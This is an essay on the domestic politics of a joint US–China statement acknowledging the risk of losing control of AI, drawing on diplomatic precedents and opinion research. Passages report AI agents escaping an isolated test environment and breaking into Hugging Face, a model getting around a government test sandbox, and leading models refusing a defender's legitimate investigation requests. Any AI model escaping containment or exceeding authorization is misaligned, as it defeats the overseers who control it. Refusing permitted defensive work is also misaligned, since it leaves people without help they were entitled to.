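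Global Times, a state-run newspaper, responded the next day with an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, The Korea Times reported. Global Times complained that Amodei seemed to be writing about global security but had packed the essay with measures to contain China. On Monday Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI.

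Amodei's essay is a poor test of whether Beijing rejects every American call for limits, because he asked for both a slowdown and chip restrictions. A Chinese editor could find the warning about AI agents reasonable and still object to the restrictions, which fall on China alone. Guo asked all parties to work together. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute put the Chinese objection as a question: if Washington wants China's cooperation on safety while denying it computing power, what would that cooperation look like?

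Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, published an article on the Sunday. He wrote that AI in the hands of "hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives" could directly threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security. He cited the abilities of systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, and warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking. He also accused certain nations, meaning the United States, of using their lead to hinder innovation elsewhere.

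Chen was describing misuse more than loss of control, since the danger in those passages comes from the people who hold the technology. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* instead summarized the article as a warning that runaway AI could threaten the party's rule, and quoted an American official who thought the article reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. Both readings may be right, because Chinese officials may worry about runaway systems in private but find it easier to write about foreign enemies in public. But a reader in China who took Chen at his word would have learned to fear American hackers, which would do little to prepare them for a joint statement with the American government.

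### Naming the danger and accepting a limit

The September reactions fit the theory that Beijing can warn about the danger of AI at little political risk, but is hurt politically at home if it seems to accept American limits on the technology. The first part of this theory is well supported. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the newspaper that Xi had mentioned technological loss of control as a risk in a prominent speech in July, and that the subject was appearing more often in official speeches and documents. Xi risked little by raising it, because Chinese diplomats can argue that American companies are driving the most dangerous advances, so a warning about runaway AI also serves as a criticism of the United States. It also gives Chinese officials another reason to supervise the country's technology companies.

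The second half of the theory is harder to establish. Sullivan's remark about a "trap" is evidence that Chinese officials distrust American proposals, but it does not show that they would be punished at home for accepting one. Remler, the former State Department official who doubted Chinese claims of indifference to advanced AI, gave another reason for caution in September. He accepted that the party would not want an uncontrollable AI undermining its rule, but called it a "huge leap" to assume that Beijing would therefore want a negotiated solution, especially when it believed it was behind.

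China also accepted a limit alongside the United States in November 2024, when Xi and Biden met in Peru and agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That limit applied equally to both countries, and China did not have to give up anything it was known to want. So Chinese leaders can evidently defend a reciprocal restriction when they give up little. A restriction on training the most powerful models would be much harder to defend, because the country that is behind would have to stop before it had caught up.

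The harsh statements in September also came from the state. Guo and Chen work for Xi's government, and Global Times belongs to the party's press, so none of them was punishing Xi. They affected his later choices indirectly, by telling the public that American talk of AI safety conceals a plan to contain China. A leader who then signed a similar warning with Washington would have to explain the change. The state can create this inconsistency cost for itself and, because it controls the press, can partly remove it.

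*Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs* (Chubb 2023) considers whether authoritarian governments publicize quarrels with foreigners to mobilize people, threaten another country, divert attention or pacify the public. An editorial attacking Amodei could therefore be a message to American officials before a summit, and need not reflect pressure from Chinese readers.

### What state media reported after the summits

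Chinese state media change their tone when a summit follows a quarrel. Xi's remark at the White House in September that AI should stay under human control gave them an official line to repeat. In Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The newspaper reported Xi's warning without criticism, although two months earlier it had said an American's warning followed a Cold War playbook.

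The two governments described the AI discussion differently. Bessent said that the leaders had agreed not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) set his words beside a passage from Xinhua's account in which Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, without mentioning the military. A Chinese reader of that passage would see Xi making a sensible proposal rather than agreeing to something the Americans wanted.

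Global Times also quoted experts on what China had gained and what the United States had done wrong. Wu Xinbo, a professor at Fudan University, stressed Trump's statement that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank, said Washington needed to take concrete steps to address the negative factors it had introduced, such as the new chip rules. Chinese experts would probably treat a joint statement on AI the same way, presenting it as Xi's idea and reminding readers of the chip rules.

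It is much less clear what ordinary Chinese people thought of either understanding. Wu and He are established experts whom a state newspaper chose to quote, so their views can't be taken as the public's. Social media would be an uncertain guide too. Nationalists who posted nothing angry may have been satisfied, uninterested or censored, and censors may have left angry posts online because they wanted Americans to see them. The lack of visible backlash is consistent with the view that Xi can discuss AI risk with an American president with little political damage at home, as long as state media describe the discussion.

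### Signing as an equal

A joint text could even help Xi at home. China's leaders want their citizens to see the country as a great power that others must consult. A document on the most important new technology, signed by the United States and China alone, would be good evidence of that. Xi emphasized the two countries' equal standing in Shenzhen when he spoke of finding the right way for them to get along "as two major countries", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported.

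This argument has some support, because Li and Chen's respondents cared about China's reputation abroad. People who would be angry at a text that looked like a retreat could approve of one that raised China's standing. Shared authorship would also weaken the charge that China had accepted an American limit, because Xi could say that China helped write the text and that it bound the United States too. American critics would object to China's equal status in the text because it raised China's standing, which is also why Beijing would value it.

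However, Xi can get part of this benefit without signing anything. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Euronews put the contrast in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi could present himself as the responsible leader because Trump had not joined him, whereas he would have to share the credit for a joint statement.

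Some Chinese organizations also seem to see a risk in being too close to Americans. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reported that a delegation from a commission that advises Congress on China visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai in July 2026 and met government officials, but that leading technology companies declined to see it. The companies may have feared that the association would hurt them at home. Or they may have had nothing to gain from visitors who were collecting material for a report to Congress, while Washington was accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models.

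The status argument is most convincing when the rest of the relationship looks equal too. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. If Xi had signed a statement on AI there, Chinese nationalists could have asked why China, as an equal partner, needed American permission to rent computing power.

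## How a rival can use the text as propaganda

A government that endorses a warning about AI gives its rival something to quote. The text's propaganda value is what a government can persuade its own public, the other government's public or third countries to believe by quoting it. An accurate quotation works better than a distorted one, because nobody can refute it by producing the original.

Foreign propaganda can hurt a leader politically at home. Suppose the White House warns that people may be unable to stop advanced AI, and Global Times runs the warning under a headline about American AI being out of control. A hostile senator can then cite the headline and accuse the president of writing Beijing's propaganda. Voters who never read Chinese newspapers hear about it from the senator. Xi is better protected because the state decides which foreign headlines most Chinese people see, though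 senior officials see them anyway.

### Four things to prove with a quotation

| What the rival wants to prove | Unilateral acknowledgment | Joint text |
|---|---|---|
| The other side's technology is unsafe | Supplies more: the speaker seems to be describing its own systems | Supplies less: the sentence covers both countries' systems |
| The other side is weak or afraid | Supplies more, especially if the rival stays silent | Supplies less, though the rival can say the other side asked for talks |
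| The two countries are of equal rank | Supplies almost nothing | Supplies more: two names stand under one text |
| The other side accepted the rival's wording | Supplies something only if the speaker borrows a phrase | Supplies more: the signature is proof |

If the United States alone warns that AI systems could escape, a Chinese editor can present this as a warning about American AI systems with little distortion. That is harder to do if China has signed the same statement, because the editor then has to explain why Beijing thinks its own systems could escape too.

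A joint statement does not fully dispel the suspicion that a government acted out of fear, because one side had to propose it. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善*, Li, the head of a technology institute at a Chinese state think tank, writes that Washington increasingly realizes that no country can handle AI's risks alone, and so keeps signaling that it wants to talk. In this account, the United States is the anxious party and China only has to agree. Treasury Secretary Bessent presented the same talks as a sign of American strength. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *专家警告AI或干扰核指挥 促美中建立防范机制*, he said that the United States was still ahead in AI and was willing to discuss shared risks.

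Li also places the two countries side by side in the lead, at the same stage of development. Two signatures on a joint statement about risk would suggest the same thing, even if it were not in the text. Jessica Chen Weiss, the political scientist cited above on Chinese nationalism, told the Los Angeles Times that treating China as a significant player "is not a concession". That is a fair answer to complaints about red carpets, but it is less help to a president who has told voters that America is winning the AI race and must keep winning it.

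A joint statement can favor the side whose wording it uses. In 1985 Gorbachev signed the sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," which Reagan had already used alone, so Washington gained the propaganda value of having its rival adopt its wording. An American president who signed a text saying that AI must be "always under human control" would be adopting Xi's wording.

### Moscow's vocabulary in 1972

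Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the twelve *Basic Principles of Relations* in Moscow on 29 May 1972 (text from The American Presidency Project). They agreed to deal with each other "on the basis of peaceful coexistence" and on principles that included "equality". They also recognized that seeking "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" was inconsistent with their aims.

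"Peaceful coexistence" was a Soviet term meaning that the two systems would avoid war while the ideological struggle continued. An American reader would more likely take it to mean that the two countries would leave each other in peace. According to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, the Soviet Union drafted the declaration and the United States accepted it without significant changes. The declaration therefore gave Moscow both equal rank and its own wording, and the United Nations circulated it to third countries.

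Diplomats went on citing the Basic Principles. The US and Soviet governments began a 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war by "proceeding from the Basic Principles" (Federation of American Scientists, 1973). A later US–Soviet text, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, refers to "peaceful coexistence and equal security as set forth in the Basic Principles". But the phrase "equal security" does not appear in the Basic Principles. The nearest passage is about recognizing each side's security interests "based on the principle of equality", which is vaguer than "equal security", a phrase that sounds like something a negotiator could measure by counting missiles.

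Equality was already contentious in Washington. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), written about the arms agreements that Nixon signed on the same trip, predicted that critics would say the limits on offensive weapons ratified "not parity but Soviet superiority". That complaint was about missiles rather than the declaration, but anyone who thought the United States was signing away its lead would have taken the word "equality" as an admission of it. *Superpower Diplomacy* criticizes the declaration for a different reason, arguing that it hid the rivalry's central conflicts and so made disappointment certain.

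None of this hurt Nixon much in that November's election. The language of equality came with arms limits and a popular summit, so it is impossible to isolate any harm the language did.

### "Core interests" in 2009

The closest US–China precedent is the joint statement that Barack Obama and President Hu Jintao issued in November 2009, during Obama's first visit to Beijing. It was the first between the two countries since 1997, according to Pacific Forum. In it, the two sides "agreed that respecting each other's core interests is extremely important" to steady progress in relations. In the text published by Beijing Review (2009), this sentence comes at the end of a passage on Taiwan, sovereignty and territorial integrity. The statement did not list either country's core interests, but a reader would infer from that passage that Taiwan was one of China's.

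The phrase "core interests" came from China. In July 2009, Dai Bingguo, the senior official in charge of foreign policy, defined China's core interests as its political system and national security, its sovereignty and territorial integrity, and its stable development. Swaine found in *China's Assertive Behavior* that Chinese officials had pressed Washington for years to endorse the idea, and that American officials had always responded by restating existing policy without repeating the phrase. The 2009 statement was the first high-level US–China text to contain it.

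Washington had some warning a month before the visit, when Currie (2009) pointed out in *The Doctrine of 'Strategic Reassurance'* that Beijing was asking foreign governments to base relations on respect for its core interests. Currie urged the administration to clarify its own policy.

Diplomats could have attributed the 2009 sentence, which begins "The two sides agreed", to China alone. They did this in the 1997 joint statement, quoted by the United States Institute of Peace, where the sentence on Taiwan's importance begins "China stresses". Beijing got its view into a shared document, but nobody could quote it as an American view.

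Early in 2010 the Obama administration notified Congress of a $6.4 billion arms sale to Taiwan and arranged a meeting between Obama and the Dalai Lama, Tibet's exiled spiritual leader. Earlier presidents had done both, but Chinese officials now cited the joint statement as grounds for demanding that such sales and meetings stop. They called the statement an "important consensus" and often mentioned it alongside the three communiqués of the 1970s and 1980s on which relations officially rest. Chinese commentators, some of them serving military officers, went further, arguing that Obama had broken a promise and that China should retaliate by selling US Treasury bonds or helping less with Iran and North Korea, according to Christensen (2011), in *The Need to Pursue Mutual Interests in U.S.-PRC Relations*.

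Some observers in Washington accused the administration of weakness for accepting a phrase so closely tied to China's claim to Taiwan. Christensen, who had worked on China policy in George W. Bush's State Department, noticed that senior American officials rarely if ever used the phrase afterwards. He inferred that the Chinese side had drafted it and that the administration had quickly seen the problem.

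Obama's signature on the statement let Beijing claim that Washington had agreed, but it did not start China's campaign about its core interests. Swaine counted articles in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that mentioned those interests in foreign policy. There was one in 2001, 260 in 2009 and 325 in 2010, and most of that growth came before the statement could have had much effect. The phrase did not change American policy on Taiwan or Tibet, and Christensen reports that China's top leaders apparently did not take the punitive steps that commentators wanted.

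The phrase also caused trouble in Beijing. Christensen thinks it raised unrealistic hopes in some Chinese circles that the United States would change course. When it did not, nationalists who already thought their government was too soft on Washington could point to a broken promise. A Chinese leader who advertises an AI statement as an American concession runs the same risk, because he will have to explain the next round of US chip controls.

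### How the 2011 statement dealt with the phrase

When Hu came to Washington in January 2011, the two presidents issued a new 41-point statement (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-China Relations*, 2011). It no longer included the phrase "core interests". Swaine says that the reason is not entirely clear but that the Americans probably wanted to avoid another controversy. The Japan Times' *Hedging the glad hand to China* (2011) read the omissions as a sign that Washington thought it had gone too far to appease Beijing in 2009, particularly over Taiwan.

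But the correction was incomplete. Obama and Hu renewed their commitment to the 2009 statement in the same document, as The Japan Times also noted. An official in Beijing could therefore keep quoting the old sentence and add that Obama had reaffirmed the text containing it. Governments find it hard to retract agreed wording without starting a public dispute over it.

In 2011, the United States gained a phrase it could quote against China, much as China had quoted Washington on core interests. In a joint statement, the two governments expressed concern about North Korea's "claimed uranium enrichment program", a term that Hu Jintao avoided at the press conference, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The word "claimed" left China room to doubt that the program existed.

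### Chinese coverage of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. Some of its roughly 1,200 agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack, leading American models refused its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI that anyone can download and run.

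The break-in gave Chinese state media a very favourable story. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) in Global Times quoted an expert who said the incident had exposed "structural flaws in the US' closed approach to AI development". The article then turned to American proposals to ban Chinese models. Xinhua ran an essay on the Chinese "rescue", *从一次“救场”看AI安全治理之道* (Sun, 2026). On a news site in Hunan province, *AI失控事件敲响人工智能安全警钟* (Xu, 2026) used the break-in to oppose export controls, arguing that countries cut off from one another cannot respond together when an AI system attacks across borders.

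Some of the coverage was aimed at foreign readers. People's Daily Online's *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！ 中国製AIが事態の収拾に一役* (2026) told Japanese readers that the incident recalled the film *The Terminator* and that a Chinese AI had helped to clean up. A state portal translated the Global Times story into Spanish as *Modelo chino de código abierto ayuda a sistema estadounidense* (2026). Third countries matter because they are choosing whose AI to use. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), Washington and Beijing had spent that week arguing over this choice. The Italian news agency Adnkronos concluded independently in *Ai* that the affair had given Chinese developers unprecedented visibility.

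GLM-5.2 probably helped Hugging Face less than the headlines suggested. A Hugging Face executive said the model had helped the company contain the attack quickly. But ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read the technical reports and found no evidence that open models had provided significant defense during the attack. ChinaTalk concludes that the company used the model mostly to investigate afterwards.

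Not all the Chinese coverage was triumphant. A newspaper belonging to the science ministry gave a neutral, technical account. In *OpenAI承认其模型失控* (2026), state television's CCTV News interviewed an economist who called the behavior a natural result of more capable models, and praised OpenAI and Hugging Face for jointly investigating and disclosing it. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a study of more than 60 mainland Chinese pieces about four Western essays on AI safety. The study found credible, urgent summaries that often omitted the rivalry with the United States.

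Chinese media built all of this from a company's disclosure, without any statement from the American government. They can also use test results from third countries. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), by a Tsinghua University scholar, opens with a British government institute's report of 19 unauthorized actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. A presidential acknowledgment would therefore add little evidence that American AI is unsafe, but it would give the claim more authority and turn one company's accident into an American admission about the technology in general.

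### What Americans do with Chinese warnings

American officials could easily respond with a speech about dangerous Chinese AI that quotes China's own documents. In September 2024, a framework issued under China's internet regulator stated that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The regulator described this scenario in sharper terms a year later. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters explainer carried by Prothom Alo, cites both passages. It also reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got around the controls of a British government test environment in August 2026.

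In the best-documented American use of a Chinese warning, an official told the newspaper that security minister Chen Yixin's September article matched private thinking in Beijing. The official was citing the article as evidence of Chinese worry rather than as propaganda, and that worry is a reason to think China might negotiate. Trump, meanwhile, was arguing that American fears of AI helped China. The Los Angeles Times reported that he wrote of the supposed conspiracy against AI, "the only one that is happy about it is China".

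Trump's position may explain why he didn't use the Chinese warnings as propaganda. A president who quotes Beijing on runaway AI as proof that Chinese systems are dangerous has to accept that runaway AI is a real danger, and in September Trump was calling it a hoax. Chinese commentators have a similar difficulty portraying American warnings as fear. Zheng (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, writes that American companies' warnings have a real basis but may also serve their competitive interests. A writer who suspects the warnings are partly a business tactic can't easily dismiss them as panic.

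### Each speaks for the other

On 24 September 2026, a few hours before he met Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence where it was. He added, "That is China's position also." At the White House, Xi then called for AI to always remain under human control.

The two positions don't directly contradict each other. Xi did not ask anyone to slow down, and a government can keep AI under human control, or believe that it does, without limiting its development. But Trump told Americans in his post that Xi saw no need for anything new, while in his speech Xi seemed to be asking for something new. Trump's version was clearly useful to him, because if China also wants no limits, Americans who want them are asking their country to stop alone.

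According to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout of the meeting, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries "should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI". Stan (2026) noted in *‘Always under human control’* that the White House had not published a readout by Friday morning, so at that point the only official account of what Trump had said about AI in the Oval Office was China's.

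Trump may well have said what the readout attributes to him, but a readout is one party's summary, and no transcript is public. He may also have had grounds for his post, since Bessent had met his Chinese counterpart days earlier. Without an agreed sentence, though, neither public could check the other government's version.

### Whether a shared sentence prevents misquotation

Supporters of a joint text can fairly say that it would have prevented some of this. If both leaders had signed a statement that "advanced AI systems could come to act in ways people cannot stop", Trump could not plausibly have posted that China wanted AI left alone because it saw no problem. Beijing would not have needed to describe Trump's views itself, because the text would have stated them.

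The case of 2009 is awkward for this argument, because Beijing accurately quoted words that Obama had agreed to. The dispute was over what those words covered, and his agreement made China's reading harder to dismiss. Pacific Forum's *Issues & Insights Vol. 10* observed that Americans in its discussions with Chinese scholars claimed to understand "core interests", but hardly anyone had checked whether the two sides meant the same thing.

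Agreeing on a joint text didn't stop Hu from speaking for Obama. At their press appearance in November 2009, Hu said he had told Obama how important it was to "respect and accommodate" each other's core interests and major concerns, according to the USC U.S.-China Institute. In the joint statement, the two governments had agreed only on "respecting" core interests. Hu then summarized Obama's position on Taiwan while Obama stood beside him.

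A shared sentence protects a leader against invented quotations but not against hostile interpretation. Some sentences leave more room for interpretation than others. "Core interests" was one side's term, had no agreed definition, and came with a duty to respect those interests, which a government could fail to do. The hypothetical AI sentence has none of these features. It uses ordinary words, associated with neither government, to describe what machines might do. If negotiators had written "super intelligence" or "always under human control" instead, one leader could have claimed the text as his own.

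Beijing would still try to get more out of the statement. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reported that Global Times, in its September editorial against Amodei, argued that shutting out China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. If the United States had signed a statement recognizing that danger, the newspaper could present every new chip restriction as Washington worsening a risk it had officially acknowledged. The White House could reply that it had agreed only that the danger was real. That reply would be much weaker if the negotiators had added, as they usually do, that the two sides agreed to work together to reduce the danger.

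## Reciprocity as political cover

A joint statement gives the rival something to quote, but it also gives each leader political cover, meaning an answer to critics at home. If a senator complains that the president has told the world American AI may be uncontrollable, the president can reply that Xi signed the same sentence about Chinese AI. A president who had issued the warning alone could not give that answer.

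China's signature would also weaken the complaint Republicans made against Biden in 2023, that he had given something and received nothing. It would spread responsibility for the warning too. If shares in AI companies fell the day after, a president who had signed with Xi could say that the governments of the two leading AI powers had reached the same conclusion, rather than having to defend his judgment alone. This would help only a little, because the president is the only one of the two whom American voters can punish.

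The president can also use China's admission to win support at home. A senator who wants strict chip controls might welcome an official Chinese statement that people may be unable to stop advanced AI, because it is a reason not to sell China the chips. China would dislike that use of the statement but could hardly deny having agreed to it.

### Bargaining at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes leaders in this position as playing two games at once. They negotiate with foreign governments while also dealing with their own parties, legislators, officials and interest groups, who can stop them from carrying out what they agree abroad. A move that is sensible in one game may be foolish in the other.

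Putnam used the term "win-set" for the range of agreements that would win a leader enough support at home. People at home have to accept or reject an agreement as it stands, because changing it means renegotiating with the other government. Two leaders can therefore agree only on something that lies in both win-sets. The sentences and judgments below are invented to illustrate this.

| Possible joint sentence | Acceptable in Washington? | Acceptable in Beijing? |
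|---|---|---|
| "AI should benefit humanity." | Yes | Yes |
| "Advanced AI systems could come to act in ways people cannot stop." | Probably | Probably |
| "Restrictions on chips make this danger worse." | No | Yes |
| "Neither country will train a more powerful model until it can prove that people will control it." | No | No |

Only the first two sentences could become a joint text, and the first is too weak to count as an acknowledgment of the risk.

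Even without a Senate vote, a joint statement on AI needs what Putnam called ratification, meaning any domestic decision necessary to endorse an agreement or carry it out. Congress could withhold money from the officials who are supposed to follow up on the statement. Ratification also happens in countries without free elections. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special say over a naval treaty. Xi likewise needs senior officials to tolerate what he signs.

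Putnam's main example was the 1978 Bonn summit, where the leaders of the large Western economies traded promises. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, agreed to a stimulus worth 1 percent of national output. Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan's Takeo Fukuda pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth.

Schmidt acted reluctant in public, but he privately favored the stimulus and "let himself be pushed" into it. His finance ministry, his coalition partner and the bankers opposed it, and he might not have overcome them without the summit. American negotiators sometimes even invited foreign governments to press Washington harder to cut its oil imports.

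A president who privately wanted to warn about AI could use Xi in the same way, by telling reluctant colleagues that China would sign the statement only if he did. But Schmidt's partners were allies, and Putnam expected foreign pressure to backfire more often when people at home see its source as an adversary. Few Americans would be reassured to hear that Beijing had pushed their president to sign.

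The Bonn deal also depended on people inside each government who already wanted the policy for domestic reasons. The closest American equivalent on AI is the group of 29 House Democrats and 17 senators who asked for talks with China in September 2026. They could defend a joint statement in Congress, but they belong to the party that opposes Trump.

Trump's own views may be a bigger obstacle than the public's. Putnam argues that a leader can block a deal his country would accept, and that he tends to avoid deals that would force him to find new supporters. Judging by the polls, most Americans would probably accept a statement that only warns about AI. But a president who has promised to leave AI alone may not want to depend on Democrats to defend him for issuing one.

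Putnam thought an obvious compromise, such as a 50–50 split, could be easier to sell at home. One sentence that applies equally to both countries is about as even as a text can be. It is also a good bargaining position, because Trump could tell Xi that Congress would tolerate the sentence as it stood but revolt if the negotiators added a phrase about chips, and Xi would have reason to believe him. Xi would find it harder to claim domestic pressure in return, because foreign governments doubt that an entrenched dictator faces much.

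Each leader also has an interest in helping the other succeed at home. Putnam observed that a concession works best when it wins over undecided people, even if it is worth less to the country as a whole. If China released a detained American, as Republican senators demanded in 2023, that might help Trump in Congress more than a larger general trade concession would. But critics could then look for what Trump had given China in exchange.

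### When the second signature costs more than it saves

A joint statement reduces the concession cost but adds an association cost from signing with the rival. To compare the two in a simple, illustrative formula, let G be the concession cost of a unilateral acknowledgment, r the share of that cost that reciprocity removes, and S the association cost.

cost of a unilateral acknowledgment = G

cost of a joint text = (1 − r)G + S

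The joint text does less political damage when (1 − r)G + S < G, which simplifies to rG > S. This means that the cover from the rival's signature outweighs the anger it causes.

The numbers below are invented, and higher ones mean a larger loss of support.

| Audience | G | r | S | Cost of a unilateral acknowledgment | Cost of a joint text | Cheaper form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10 | 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Joint text |
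| Hawkish | 20 | 0.2 | 9 | 20 | 16 + 9 = 25 | Unilateral |

The moderates dislike the warning somewhat, but China's signature removes most of their objection. The hawks see the warning as a larger concession, are little reassured by China's promise to agree, and are much angrier to see the president sign with Xi. China's signature therefore reduces the president's loss by 4 points among moderates and increases it by 5 among hawks.

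A president needs support from both moderates and hawks. If w is the share of moderates among the people whose support he needs, the joint text does him less political harm overall when 4w > 5(1 − w), that is, when w is above five ninths, or about 56 percent. A president who needs support from the whole country might meet that condition, but a candidate in a party primary full of hawks might not.

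The value of reciprocity also depends on how much the sentence seems to concede. Suppose moderates think a very mild warning gives away almost nothing, so that G is 2 instead of 10, while r and S stay the same. A unilateral statement then has a political cost of 2 points and a joint one has a cost of 0.8 + 2 = 2.8, so the joint statement has the higher cost even among moderates.

Reciprocity gives supporters of a joint acknowledgment little political cover, because a statement that only admits a danger concedes little. China's signature would be much more valuable on a promise to limit AI. The political damage from associating with China might also be smaller for a mild statement, but a photograph of the two presidents signing it would attract attention however mild the wording was.

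The formula leaves out the inconsistency cost because a president who used to dismiss the danger contradicts himself whether he signs alone or with Xi. It also limits r to a share between zero and one, but some hawks might see China's signature as proof that the text favors China. For them r would be negative, and a joint statement would always have a higher political cost than signing alone.

G and r would be different for Xi. His G would rise whenever Washington tightened its chip controls, and his r might be high because an American signature would make the text look less like an American demand.

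### Whether people insist on reciprocity

Climate policy offers some evidence about r, because American politicians have argued for decades about whether the United States should act before China. In 1997 the Senate resolved that the country should not sign a climate agreement unless developing countries also accepted scheduled commitments in the same period. George W. Bush later criticized the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, partly because it demanded too little of developing countries.

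Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, examined whether ordinary people think the same way. They used existing surveys and their own experiments to distinguish people whose views on climate policy depend on other countries from those whose views do not.

| Survey | Respondents | Act whatever others do | Act only if others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Marshall Fund, 2009 | Americans | 76% | 24% |
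| German Marshall Fund, 2009 | Average of the US and 12 European countries | 79% | 21% |
| World Bank, 2010 | Americans | 73% | 12% |
| World Bank, 2010 | Chinese | 96% | 2% |
| Nine surveys, 2002–2013 | Americans | 80% | 13% |

The nine surveys are the most relevant to a joint statement with China. Pollsters asked whether the United States should cut emissions regardless of what other countries did, only if industrial countries did, or only if developing countries such as China and India did too. Only 9 percent of Americans with an opinion chose the last answer. The World Bank poll's wording may have encouraged people to agree that their country had a responsibility to act, but the German Marshall Fund's poll described both views evenly and got a similar result.

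Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk what the United States should do if most other countries raised or lowered their use of fossil fuels. They scored each answer from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 when other countries changed nothing. It rose to 64 when other countries made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones, but it did not fall when they increased their use.

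Just over half of respondents gave the same answer whatever other countries did. About 23 percent consistently wanted the United States to do more as other countries did more, including 28 percent of Republicans and 21 percent of Democrats, though the sample had only 176 Republicans. Another 5 percent consistently wanted the United States to do less as other countries did more.

If Americans think about AI in the same way, most of them would accept an official warning without China's signature. Their G would be low, so China could do little to reduce it. But a matching Chinese admission would make the warning more acceptable to perhaps a quarter of the public, enough to affect an election or a close vote in Congress.

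When American adults learned that China supported a climate treaty, their support for signing it rose on average, though American college students' support hardly changed. Average support fell among both Americans and Chinese when they learned that the other country did not support the treaty.

Reciprocity probably matters more for AI than for the climate. If the United States cuts its emissions while China keeps polluting, the American cuts do less good, but China does not gain a decisive technology. Polls on AI suggest that many Americans would fear losing their lead if the United States slowed down while China kept developing AI. A warning does not slow either country down, but critics could persuade voters that a slowdown would come next.

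In another experiment, Tingley and Tomz described a country that was sharply increasing its use of fossil fuels after promising to reduce it. They told half of the respondents that the country had only said it would reduce its use, and the other half that it had signed a treaty to do so. The treaty raised support for cutting off trade from 37 to 51 percent and support for public criticism from 48 to 59 percent. A signed promise on AI might make Americans more willing to punish China for breaking it, which would help a president answer the charge that China could cheat freely. A text that only acknowledges the risk would not have this benefit.

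### When the adversary likes the proposal

People often think less of a proposal when they learn that an adversary made or accepted it. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation, and it is the best available evidence for S.

In the 1980s Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep American and Soviet cuts in nuclear weapons. They described the same plan each time but varied who they said had proposed it.

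| Supposed author | Share who thought the plan was even-handed or favored the United States |
|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

The share was 36 points lower under Gorbachev's name than under that of the neutral analysts. The penalty for a joint statement should be smaller, because the American president's name would be on it too. Pedestrians in one liberal area also do not represent the country, though there is little reason to think more hawkish Americans would have trusted Gorbachev more.

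*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same effect with real peace plans. Israeli Jews rated their own government's plan less favorably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

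Jewish hawks, but not Jewish doves, also thought a proposal was relatively bad for their own people and good for the Palestinians when the researchers attributed it to Israel's dovish government. A president whom hawks consider soft on China could therefore lose their support for the wording of a warning even before Xi signs it.

A third study examined whether people interpret the terms of a proposal differently depending on who wrote it. This risk is greater for an ambiguous phrase such as "human control" than for a plain sentence about machines that people cannot stop.

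An adversary's acceptance can reduce support for a proposal even when one's own side made it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, Maoz (2006) showed Israeli Jews a press report about a compromise that Israel had offered. They rated the compromise higher when they read that the Palestinians had rejected it than when they read that the Palestinians had accepted it. A US president who writes the joint statement himself and then persuades Xi to sign it would be in a similar position.

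The effect in this experiment came from doves, while hawks rated the compromise the same either way. Perhaps the hawks already disliked it so much that Palestinian acceptance could not make it look worse. If so, China's signature might lose a president more support among people open to the warning than the invented table above assumes. Hawks might oppose both forms, in which case the moderates' reactions would determine which form lost less support.

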